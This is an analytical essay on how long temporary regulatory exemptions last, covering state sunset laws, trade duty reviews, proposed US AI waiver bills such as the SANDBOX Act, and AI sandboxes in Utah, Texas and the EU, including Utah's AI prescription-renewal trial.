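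The end dates in Texas are binding, because an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. In 2019 the state plumbing board nearly closed because the two chambers could not agree on a bill, not because legislators had decided that Texas could do without it. Governor Greg Abbott used emergency powers dating from Hurricane Harvey to keep the board open until 2021, when the legislature renewed it.

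### Who has to prove the case?

Sunset reviewers have often had to justify closing an agency, although the law is meant to make the agency justify its existence. They spend hundreds or thousands of hours on a review, and much of their evidence comes from the agency, its staff and the profession it regulates. The agency can easily list the licences it issued and the complaints it handled. Reviewers who want to close it have to argue that nothing bad would happen without it, which is much harder to show. The people who might gain from closure, such as customers who would pay slightly less, rarely take part.

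Ryan Quandt, an economist who favours sunset laws, writes for the Archbridge Institute that early reviews eliminated weak agencies and the rest learned how to survive them, so reviews became routine. According to a 1990 survey cited by Underhill and Ayres, twelve states had dropped their reviews, mainly because of cost, lobbying, lack of public interest and the small number of agencies that closed.

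State sunset laws have therefore led to many reviews, at least where a law assigns staff to do them. Without that staff, an end date mostly leads to a vote rather than a review. In a foreword to Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, the British peer Philip Norton warns that legislators may pass a temporary law without examining it closely because they expect a later review, and that the review may then be perfunctory. The law would then get less scrutiny than a permanent one.

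### When nobody defends an anti-dumping duty

An anti-dumping duty is an extra tariff on imports that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices. *Sunset Reviews*, from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), explains that the United States must revoke each duty after five years unless the Commerce Department finds that dumping would probably continue or return and the USITC finds that domestic producers would probably suffer again.

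The duty benefits those producers, so they are in roughly the same position as the dairy when its waiver comes up for renewal. They have to tell the Commerce Department that they want to take part in the review. If none does, the department must revoke the duty.

Duties on chemical brighteners from China and Taiwan ended this way in 2022, at their second five-year review. According to USITC's *Stilbenic Optical Brightening Agents From China and Taiwan; Termination of Five-Year Reviews*, no domestic producer had responded. The Commerce Department announced the revocation on 29 December but backdated it to 27 November, so the delay did not extend the duties, unlike in the case of the coach builders' exemption.

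The result is different if the domestic producers respond and the foreign companies stay silent. That happened in a review, begun in 1998, of the duty on French sorbitol, a sweetener. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Final Results of Expedited Sunset Review* records that the department carried out a shortened review and found that ending the duty would probably lead to more dumping. In shortened reviews the USITC generally holds no hearing and relies on the available facts, including its own earlier findings.

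A single continuation rate for all anti-dumping duties would hide this difference because it would combine duties that nobody wanted any more with duties that an industry fought to keep. Only the second group shows how the agencies decide disputes. This kind of rule is good at removing measures whose beneficiaries have lost interest, but much less effective against measures that somebody still values.

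### Do sunset laws make states richer?

The largest claimed benefit comes from *An Iridescent Sunset* (2025), by Tanner Jones and Quandt, which compares income growth in states that adopted sunset laws with growth in states that had not, over about sixty years. According to Quandt's summary, adoption is associated with a rise in real output per person of about 27 per cent, or $9,000, within ten years. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27 to 60 per cent for laws that provide for agency reviews.

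Even the lower figure is hard to believe. A 27 per cent gain over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. American output per person has typically grown by about 2 per cent a year, so a sunset law would have to more than double a state's growth for a decade. Yet most states close only about a tenth of the bodies they review, many of them tiny, and Waller could not detect an effect even on government spending.

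A more likely explanation is that the adopting states differed in other ways. The oil-producing states of Alaska, Texas and Louisiana all have sunset laws, and oil prices soared in the late 1970s. Most adopting states also passed their laws within about six years, which left few states for comparison. Quandt acknowledges that the average effect is much smaller without the poorly matched states, and that some groups of adopters show no gain or a loss.

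Jones and Quandt also studied laws that put end dates on regulations instead of agencies. In Tennessee, new rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. The state's output per person ended up about $3,000 higher than in a weighted mix of similar states. This estimate is more plausible, but it comes from one state, and the results for New Hampshire and Utah were inconclusive.

Both researchers' employers have an interest in the result. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for lighter regulation and calls the paper "the most rigorous empirical test to date". Jones works for Vulcan Technologies, which sells AI tools for analysing regulations. The paper appeared in an academic journal and its data are public, so other economists can check it. Until they do, it is weak evidence that sunset laws raise incomes. It also does not address whether temporary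 measures end.

### From laws and agencies to exemptions

None of these studies compares similar measures with and without an end date, so none can show that the date itself ends them. In Lewis's comparison, which comes closest, agencies designed to be temporary closed at several times the rate of others. But legislators probably made those agencies temporary because their work was short-term.

The rates for state agencies probably don't apply to exemptions. Exemptions should be easier to end, because closing an agency means moving its staff and finding someone else to do its work, whereas when the dairy's waiver ends, the old inspection rule is already in place. On the other hand, a state agency needs a vote of the legislature to survive, while a waiver may need only one official's signature, which is how the guards' gun provision lasted.

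The finding about passage applies better here, and it complicates the case for time limits. Suppose legislators would approve 20 of 100 proposed safety exemptions if they had to be permanent, but 50 if they could be temporary. Even if most of those 50, say 30, expired on time, 20 would remain, as many as if time limits had never existed, and the public would have borne the risks of the other 30 while they lasted.

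## How long could the AI waivers proposed in Congress last?

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let companies that use AI apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations and renew each waiver up to four times, so a waiver could last ten years. By comparison, Utah's AI programme allows 24 months.

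Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Cruz's SANDBOX Act had no cosponsors by June 2026 and had not moved since its introduction, according to AIP's page on the bill (2025). But its text sets out every step of the waiver process, so we can work out how long a waiver could last.

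### Getting a waiver

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, would run the programme. The full text, in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), covers any product that contains AI and any business model or production method that uses it. If the dairy's sensor relied on machine-learning software and the milk rule were a federal regulation, the dairy could apply for a waiver.

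OSTP could waive nearly any federal regulation or agency guidance, including regulations that Congress expressly told an agency to write. It could not waive statutes or state laws, as Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*. Kraus also reports that the US Chamber of Commerce has already asked the government to loosen requirements that lenders explain why they refused someone credit, which is hard to do with some AI models. Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives, has asked for the Federal Reserve to exempt generative AI from its 2011 guidance on banks' use of quantitative models.

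A company would apply to OSTP, naming each rule it wanted waived and explaining why the benefits would outweigh the risks. OSTP would have 14 days to pass the application to the agency responsible for the rule, and the agency would have 90 days to decide, which could be extended once by 30 days. If the agency missed its deadline, OSTP would presume that the agency had no objection, and OSTP could go ahead. Agencies often miss such deadlines, as EPA did with most small refineries' petitions.

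If the agency refused before the deadline, the company could appeal to OSTP, which could approve the waiver itself if it thought the appeal answered the agency's concerns. OSTP could also apply for a waiver on its own initiative and then let companies ask to use it. If an agency refused OSTP's application, OSTP would rule on its own appeal. Critics fear that the deadlines and OSTP's power to overrule agencies would tilt decisions towards approval, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*. They have good reason, since an agency could not block a waiver by staying silent or, in most cases, by objecting.

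Agencies would keep one source of influence, because a waiver would take effect only once the company had a written agreement with both OSTP and the head of the agency. An agency that disagreed might refuse to sign, though the bill does not provide for such a refusal.

The agreement would have to include terms to reduce the risks described in the agency's written decision. But an agency that missed its deadline would have written no decision, so the agreement might contain very little. OSTP would then have few grounds to revoke the waiver, because it could do so only if the company broke the agreement.

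### Renewal unless something has changed

OSTP "shall grant" a company's request for renewal, but can refuse if relevant information or circumstances have materially changed, requiring a new or amended application, or if the company has broken its agreement and cannot fix the violation. The agencies that considered the original application have no role in the renewal.

Under these rules, after two years the dairy would not have to show that its sensor worked or that it still needed the waiver. If the data showed more contaminated batches, OSTP could treat that as a material change. If nobody had collected good data, OSTP would have to renew the waiver. Small refineries, by contrast, have to prove their need again every year, as methyl bromide users did.

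Near-automatic renewal helps companies that need to invest. A company building an AI medical device could be as wary of investing under an unpredictable exemption as small refineries were. The SANDBOX Act would give it reasonable confidence that its waiver would last ten years, as long as the OSTP director, whom the president appoints, did not read "materially changed" too broadly. A hostile director could probably refuse many renewals on that ground, while a friendly one might never use it. If OSTP granted 99 per cent of renewal requests at each of the four decisions, 96 per cent of the waivers whose holders kept applying would last the full ten years.

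Between renewals, OSTP could revoke a waiver only if it found that the company had breached its agreement. It would have to give the company at least 30 days to correct the breach, and could keep granting further 30-day periods. If a product turned out to be dangerous in an unforeseen way that the agreement did not cover, OSTP could not revoke the waiver as long as the company complied with the agreement. NHTSA, by contrast, can end a vehicle exemption just because it no longer serves the public interest.

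The bill sets no deadline for OSTP to decide on a renewal, so the general federal holdover rule might keep a waiver in force while OSTP considered the request. Opponents could challenge a renewal in court once OSTP granted it, because the bill lets courts review that decision. They would have to show that OSTP had ignored a material change or an uncorrected breach.

### What happens after ten years

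The bill does not stop a company from applying again when its ten years run out. The limit applies only to renewals of an existing waiver, and the bill requires no gap before a new application. An applicant must confirm that it will obey all statutes and regulations once its testing under the programme ends, but a new waiver would let the testing continue, so that commitment would not yet apply. A company might also apply through a new subsidiary, because the limit applies to "the person" who holds the waiver. Any new application would go back to the agency, which could object again, but OSTP could again overrule it.

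The programme would close 12 years after OSTP set it up. The bill leaves open whether waivers still running on that day would end too. They probably would not, because the subsection that sets each waiver's two-year term allows only the exceptions it contains, and the programme's closing date is in a different subsection.

On that reading, a company that received its first waiver six months after the programme opened could renew it until year ten and a half, then get a new one and stay exempt until year twelve and a half. A waiver that began on the programme's last day could run to year fourteen. While exempt, each company would have to tell its customers that the product was "a temporary demonstration".

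Congress could also move the closing date, as Utah's legislature did with its AI law.

### An annual list of rules to repeal

A waiver's end date would matter much less if Congress repealed the rule first. Every year, on the first day after 1 May when both chambers were in session, OSTP would have to send Congress a "special message". In it, OSTP would recommend amending or repealing certain rules because companies had operated safely without them. Any member could then propose a joint resolution covering some or all of those rules. A joint resolution becomes law in the same way as a bill.

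OSTP's message to Congress would be one-sided. OSTP could recommend repealing a rule "for any reason", and it would have to explain why each rule that companies had asked to have waived "should be amended or repealed", including rules that agencies had refused to waive. Taken literally, this gives OSTP no way to say in the message that a trial had shown a rule to be necessary. OSTP would describe harm to the public in a separate annual report.

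OSTP could recommend repealing a rule without waiting for a waiver to run for any minimum time. Congress could then repeal the rule a few months after the first company stopped following it. Repeal would also release everyone who had to obey the rule, whether or not they used AI. In the dairy's case, farms with neither an inspector nor a sensor could sell untested milk.

It is less clear how easily Congress could act on the list. Under the bill, a committee would have ten legislative days to consider a resolution before losing control of it, and the House would have two hours to debate it. Kraus writes that the resolution would need only majority votes and could not be filibustered, meaning senators could not block a vote by refusing to end debate.

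The official text from the U.S. Congress does not go that far, because it bars Senate debate on whether to take up the resolution but sets no limit on debate about the resolution itself. Opponents could therefore probably still filibuster a repeal, and its supporters would need 60 votes to stop them. The Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn recent regulations, limits the equivalent debate to ten hours. The drafters may have meant to include a limit, and a later version could easily add one. Agencies can also repeal their own regulations through the ordinary process, without waiting for Congress.

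### A limited trial or a permanent carve-out?

Cruz presents the bill as a way to run limited trials. At a hearing on the day he introduced it, he said a sandbox would give entrepreneurs room to build within "guardrails for safety and accountability". He said it was "NOT a free pass" and that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI". The Senate Commerce Committee published his remarks as *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*.

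That last claim cannot be right for a waived rule, since a waiver lets its holder do what other companies may not. It is closer to the truth for the rest of the law. Consumers could still sue for actual damages, and prosecutors could still charge companies with any offence the waiver did not name. Companies would also have to report harmful incidents to OSTP and the agency within 72 hours. These are real protections, but a customer who would normally win by showing that a company had broken a regulation might struggle if the regulation no longer applied to it.

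The SANDBOX Act describes companies offering products "on a limited basis" but, unlike Britain's financial sandbox, does not limit how many customers they can have. A company could serve millions of people for a decade under the bill.

Cruz also argues that the waivers would produce evidence for better rules. Congress would receive regular reports on how often OSTP had waived each rule, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The companies would have to report on their customers, risks, accidents and benefits at the start, middle and end of the first two years, but the bill does not require anyone independent to check these reports. The bill's four stated purposes concern AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation, and do not include finding out whether the waived rules are needed.

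Critics object most strongly to the length of the waivers. In a letter on the website of the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, a coalition argued that a decade was "far more time than could ever be necessary" for a pilot. Ten years is long for a sandbox. The EU's pilot for blockchain trading allows six years, and South Korea's financial sandbox allows at most five and a half.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* warned that OSTP could hand out "nearly limitless exemptions" with little transparency or oversight. The broad definitions support the warning about exemptions. The complaint about transparency seems overstated, because companies would have to disclose their participation on a public website, and Congress would receive each participant's name and a list of the rules waived for it. Oversight would be weak mainly because OSTP would promote the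 programme, decide appeals and grant renewals.

The Center for American Progress called the bill's AI policy a "Trojan Horse" for deregulation in the title of a September 2026 report, but some of the bill's supporters state that aim openly. In *WTAS*, the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, praised the bill for creating "real pathways for permanent reforms". Americans for Tax Reform hoped the bill would give Congress a list of "every dumb rule standing in the way" to remove. These supporters and the critics largely agree that the waivers could lead to permanent change but disagree about whether the rules are worth keeping.

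The answer surely varies by rule. Vehicle standards that assume a human driver make little sense for a car without one, and a trial could show what should replace them. Kraus sensibly points out that self-driving cars arguably need new standards rather than none, and that the bill allows Congress to amend rules but does nothing to encourage it to amend them rather than repeal them.

### The AI labs in the crypto bill

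Financial firms could get a separate kind of waiver under the CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate cryptocurrency. In July 2026 Senate Republicans published a version that would require six financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve, to set up "AI innovation labs". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026), banks and other regulated firms could use the labs to test AI projects without "unduly burdensome regulation or enforcement". Firms could start applying a year after the bill became law, and would have to show that their projects protected consumers and financial stability and kept up defences against money laundering.

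Davis Wright Tremaine's summary gives no maximum length for a project and no renewal rule. An earlier House bill for similar labs, which Representative French Hill introduced in July 2025, would automatically approve a project if the regulator missed a second deadline, according to congress.wiki's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025). Under the SANDBOX Act, an agency's silence would only allow OSTP to proceed.

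Americans for Financial Reform (2026) and 77 other groups told Senate leaders that the entry threshold was far too low and that "virtually any company that uses AI" could ask for a waiver. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), which described the scheme as one for small businesses, objected that firms might hold down their profits and staff numbers to stay in it. If eligibility does depend on size, a firm would lose its exemption if it grew too large, as a small refinery can. That would be a useful limit on successful firms, but a firm could avoid it by staying small.

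The Senate Banking Committee approved its part of the CLARITY Act by 15 votes to 9 in May, according to *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text* (2026), from Sen. Cynthia Lummis's office. Senators added the labs afterwards, when they merged that text with another committee's. A senator who wanted rules for cryptocurrency would then have had to accept the labs too, much as Kysar describes with tax extenders.

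In September 2026 a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50. *This bill could reshape crypto in America* (Nam, 2026) reported the vote as a defeat, but it was procedural, so the bill was still pending on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). The vote is poor evidence of what senators thought of the labs, since most of the bill was about cryptocurrency and one of the hardest disputes was over ethics rules for public officials.

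### A three-year block on state laws

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), written by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would block state laws on AI development for three years. Developers would not have to apply for this temporary exemption. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing certain AI laws for ten years. The shorter term may be easier for undecided members to accept.

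Congress could extend the block beyond three years by passing another law. That is much harder than getting a renewal from OSTP, because it needs approval from both chambers and usually the president. States would also be better organised opponents than an exempt company's customers usually are. On paper, this time limit is therefore firmer than the one in the SANDBOX Act.

However, the closest precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, also began as a three-year block on the states, and Congress eventually made it permanent. Kraus notes that Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm have cited the internet policy of those years as a success for light regulation.

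Unlike the other case, the House draft also covers federal governance of the most advanced AI, so developers might have federal duties in place of the state ones. If those duties worked well, Congress would have a defensible reason to make the block permanent. If they turned out to be weak, developers would gain the most from an extension, and the public would have the strongest reason to oppose it.

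| Proposal | How long the exemption lasts | How it continues | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act | Two years, or ten with renewals | OSTP must renew unless circumstances have materially changed or the company is in uncorrected breach | No action after introduction, as of June 2026 |
| CLARITY Act's AI labs | No term given in Davis Wright Tremaine's summary | No rule given in the summary | Senate declined to take up the bill in September 2026; pending in October |
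| House draft's block on state laws | Three years | Congress would have to pass another law | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills expire with it. Supporters of these proposals would then have to introduce them again.

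## What has happened to AI waivers already in use?

Utah has been signing AI waivers since December 2024, and the first have reached their end dates. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), or H.B. 320, allows two twelve-month extensions instead of one, so since 6 May 2026 a waiver can last 36 months rather than 24. The oldest agreement was 17 months old at the time, so no company had reached the 24-month limit.

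The House passed the bill 69 to 0 and the Senate passed it 28 to 0, according to the Better Utah Institute, and the only vote against it came in a House committee, which approved it 7 to 1. The bill also requires the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the programme, to audit participants regularly. Legislators voted on the longer limit and the audits together, so the votes don't show what they thought of a third year on its own.

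The office must still answer an extension request before the term runs out, so a company cannot keep its waiver past the term while it waits for an answer, as the coach builders did. In *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the office calls the programme "genuinely temporary" and promises that the ordinary rules will apply in full after the second extension. But the sections that H.B. 320 amended do not stop a company from applying for a new agreement.

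The Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* (2024) sets the criteria for an extension. The office may consider whether the company's participation benefited the programme, how much more the state could learn, whether a new AI law is on the way, and any other relevant factor. It can refuse for any lawful reason. The list doesn't name safety, though safety surely counts as relevant. Because the criteria emphasise learning, a trial that has produced little evidence may have a better case for an extension than one that has produced a clear answer. That is sensible for an experiment, but it gives a company little reason to produce evidence quickly.

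### ElizaChat

Utah's first agreement was with ElizaChat, the developer of an app meant to improve teenage students' mental wellness. If the app had a conversation reserved for licensed therapists, the company would get 30 days to correct the problem. The exemption was narrow and did not license the app to provide therapy.

ElizaChat's first term would have ended in December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* records the signing but no extension or result. By then the company may not have needed an extension, because the legislature had passed a law on mental health chatbots earlier that year. The AI office believes this law gave companies "a defined path" to offer such tools in Utah, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

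So permanent rules for this kind of product arrived before the first trial's year was up. The trial agreement dated from December, and Utah's legislature does most of its work between January and March, so the trial can't have contributed much evidence to the rules. The office also signed an agreement in 2025 with Dentacor for AI that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

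### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

The best-documented waiver belongs to Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. A patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

Ordinarily, only licensed professionals may prescribe. For its trial of AI prescription renewals, Utah relaxed its laws on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that, legally, the state promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct as long as the company kept to the contract. Patients can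 still sue, and privacy law still applies.

The trial reduces physician review in stages. In the original design, as Healthesystems describes it, a physician would approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would check every decision after it was made. From then on, they would review only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

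The office later tightened the first stage. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 filled prescriptions of its own and get the office's approval before it can move on. If there were ten groups, doctors would check 2,500 renewals in advance instead of 250. This is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of blood pressure pills would reveal very little about an asthma drug. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of drugs.

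The stricter test also slows the trial. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them. These figures come from data that the company reported to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises. If the completed requests are the renewals that count towards the threshold, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 by the end of September.

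### What the first year found

In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the launch, the office reported no serious safety incidents. The company rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and the doctors as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages.

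The company has claimed 97 per cent agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians began checking the results for the state and were still doing so in November. They flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If they looked only at renewals that the AI had completed, that is more than 2 per cent of those they reviewed. Nobody has shown that these 13 patients were harmed, but the flagged cases make the claim of no adverse events less reassuring, since a patient on the wrong medicine may not notice for months.

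An agreement rate also can't reveal an error that the doctors and the AI both make. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid problems, need regular blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found nothing in the public documents to show that the system could see patients' laboratory results or their doctors' notes. They wrote that the system's rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't see.

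Faster renewals could also help patients who have run out of pills and can't get an appointment. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that 125,000 Americans die preventable deaths each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals would help only some of them. The trial had not measured this benefit, so nobody can yet weigh it against the errors.

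### The doctors object

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the agency that licenses the state's doctors, learned about the trial only after the system was live. In April 2026, it recommended suspending the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement and that patients who go without one could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

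The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the trial was already operating at the ordinary standard of care because physicians were still approving every renewal. That was a good answer about the first stage, but it didn't address the board's main worry, which was what would happen when doctors stopped checking in advance. The department did point out that it could cancel the agreement if the trial missed its safety benchmarks.

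Doctors resemble the milk inspectors in the dairy example. They know where mistakes are likely, they are organised, and an AI system that renews prescriptions takes over some of their work. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board that June to urge strong safeguards. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported in July that a panel of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the trial.

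The objections did not stop this trial, but they changed how Utah supervises AI trials. The medical board set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals. The office now also promises to send them to outside evaluators for clinical and technical checks.

### The end of Doctronic's first term

Doctronic's first twelve months ran from October 2025 to October 2026, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy, which says that any continuation requires its decision and is not automatic. The AI started renewing prescriptions only in December, a state spokeswoman told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the public announcement came in January. The AI therefore operated for about ten months of the first year.

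The trial appears to have continued past its end date. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described it on 1 December 2026 as still running under an agreement. If so, Doctronic has presumably received an extension, because Utah's law doesn't let a waiver continue while an extension request is pending. It may instead have signed a new agreement.

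An extension would be easy to defend, since the trial had barely begun to test renewals without a doctor's prior approval. But the office would have had to grant it by October, while the volunteer clinicians were still reviewing the results. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) calls for the company's final report within 30 days after the agreement ends, so an extension would probably delay that report too. The office gets monthly reports in the meantime, but it would decide on each extension without the company's full account of the trial.

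### From renewing drugs to choosing them

Utah expanded the programme in October 2026, around the time Doctronic's first term ended. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new trials that could eventually run without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, Nolla Health will diagnose and treat mild acne, and Expect Fitness will provide physical therapy to women after childbirth. The launch included outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

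Legion Health already had a twelve-month agreement to renew psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce described that trial as narrower than Doctronic's because it covers a single specialty.

Choosing a treatment carries more risk than renewing one, and the acne and physical therapy trials have stricter conditions. The office's published safeguards for such trials include these:

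| Stage | Human review | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| First | Two independent Utah physicians approve every prescription in advance | None: every trial starts here |
| Second | Physicians review decisions every week, after the fact | At least 95 per cent agreement over hundreds of cases, and no missed safety stops |
| Third | Monthly audits of at least 10 per cent of cases | Full review of any case with harm or disagreement |

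Nolla's system must turn away children, pregnant women and patients with severe acne. Any severe incident must be reported to the state within 24 hours and puts the system back under full human review. Returning to full review is a useful alternative to ending a waiver. An official who would hesitate to cancel a trial may be willing to move it back a stage, because patients keep the service and the company keeps its agreement.

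The office authorised an AI system to diagnose patients before it had strong evidence of what the first prescribing trial had achieved. Each company that joins the programme has a reason to want it to continue.

### A draft law with no permanent licence

In November 2026 the AI office and state representative Dave Shallenberger published a draft law on clinical AI for the legislature's 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic reports that the draft would let AI act before a clinician reviews its decision only under one of the state's temporary agreements. Whoever controls such a system would be treated as a health care provider, so patients could sue them for malpractice. No agreement could waive that liability.

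The liability rule would fill a gap. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers reported that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and required individual arbitration. The office now forbids participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, but the draft would put patient protection into statute.

The draft handles time limits less well. If a temporary agreement is the only lawful way to run an autonomous system, a company that performs well for 36 months has no permanent permission to apply for, just as firms in Utah's legal services sandbox had no permanent licence to move to. The company would have to bring doctors back, get a new agreement or persuade the legislature to change the law. By then it might have thousands of patients, and legislators would find it hard to let the service stop. The office has called the draft "not set in stone", so there is still time to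 add a way to move from a temporary agreement to permanent permission.

The legislature also has to decide whether to keep the programme itself, because the wider AI law is still scheduled for repeal on 1 July 2027, about three months before a second term for Doctronic would end. The draft makes sense only if legislators postpone the repeal again.

### Texas allows three years at the start

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, created an AI sandbox run by the state's Department of Information Resources. A company can test an AI system in the sandbox for up to 36 months, and the department can extend the test for "good cause". The act does not limit the number or length of extensions.

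A Texas company's first term is 36 months, which is the most a Utah company can get, even after two renewals. Utah officials have to look at a trial at least twice before it reaches three years. Texas officials may look just as often, since participants must report every quarter, but they don't have to decide anything.

The Texas department cannot waive the act's own prohibitions, such as its ban on AI designed to encourage people to harm themselves. It must report to the legislature each year on how many companies take part and how their systems perform. No test can reach the 36-month limit before January 2029.

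### Europe's shortcut around a safety assessment

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. The assessment checks whether the system meets the act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 46 lets a national authority allow a particular system into use before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health.

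This exemption relaxes the procedure more than the requirements a system must meet. The authority can grant it only if it concludes that the system meets the act's requirements, and it must complete the assessment "without undue delay". It must also notify the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. In an urgent case, the police or civil protection services may use a system first and ask permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all its outputs.

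Article 46 sets no fixed time limit. The permission is supposed to last only while the assessment is under way, so its length depends on how quickly the company and the assessors work. Similarly, the FDA will let manufacturers keep selling Covid tests while it reviews their applications. In both cases the company must eventually meet the ordinary standard, but a slow review extends the exemption.

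The EU's limits on testing are more precise. Under Article 60, a company can test many kinds of high-risk system in real-world conditions for six months before putting them on the market. It can extend the test by another six months without new approval if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why it needs the time. The lack of a second approval hardly matters because the test can last no more than a year in total.

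### Waivers the US government gives itself

American federal agencies can also exempt their own AI systems from safeguards. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21, which requires agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The precautions include testing before use, an assessment of likely effects, ongoing monitoring and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply.

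An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more precautions for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that the precaution would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to the agency's critical work. The officer reports the waiver to OMB, tracks it and can revoke it at any time.

The same officer therefore grants the waiver and rechecks it. That officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, so ending a waiver could mean holding up a project the officer helped start. OMB sees the waivers, but its approval isn't required, and the memo doesn't limit how long they can last. Agencies do have to publish summaries of their waivers, however, which gives outsiders some chance to notice one that has gone on too long.

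| Exemption | First term | How it continues | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah agreement | 12 months | The AI office may grant two extensions | 36 months |
| Texas sandbox | Up to 36 months | The department finds good cause | No limit |
| EU permission before assessment | While the assessment is under way | The assessment is still unfinished | No fixed limit |
| EU real-world test | Six months | The company notifies the authority and explains | 12 months |
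| US agency waiver | No set term | The agency's AI officer leaves it in place | No limit |

### Moving a rule's start date

Legislators can also postpone a rule before it takes effect. Postponements are better counted separately from waivers, because they release every company at once, without an application, a supervised trial or any reporting. When a postponement ends, companies have to start doing something new instead of returning to an old routine.

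Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to start the duties on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Commission had wanted the duties to start earlier if the standards were ready. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they remove any benefit from finishing the standards early.

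The delay was reasonable, since a company can't easily follow a standard that doesn't exist, but it may create some permanent exemptions. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply eventually. A hiring system that goes on sale in 2027 could escape the duties indefinitely, although it would have had to meet them under the original timetable.

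Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024 despite reservations. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate unlawfully in decisions about things such as jobs, loans and housing. The law was due to start on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature delayed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027.

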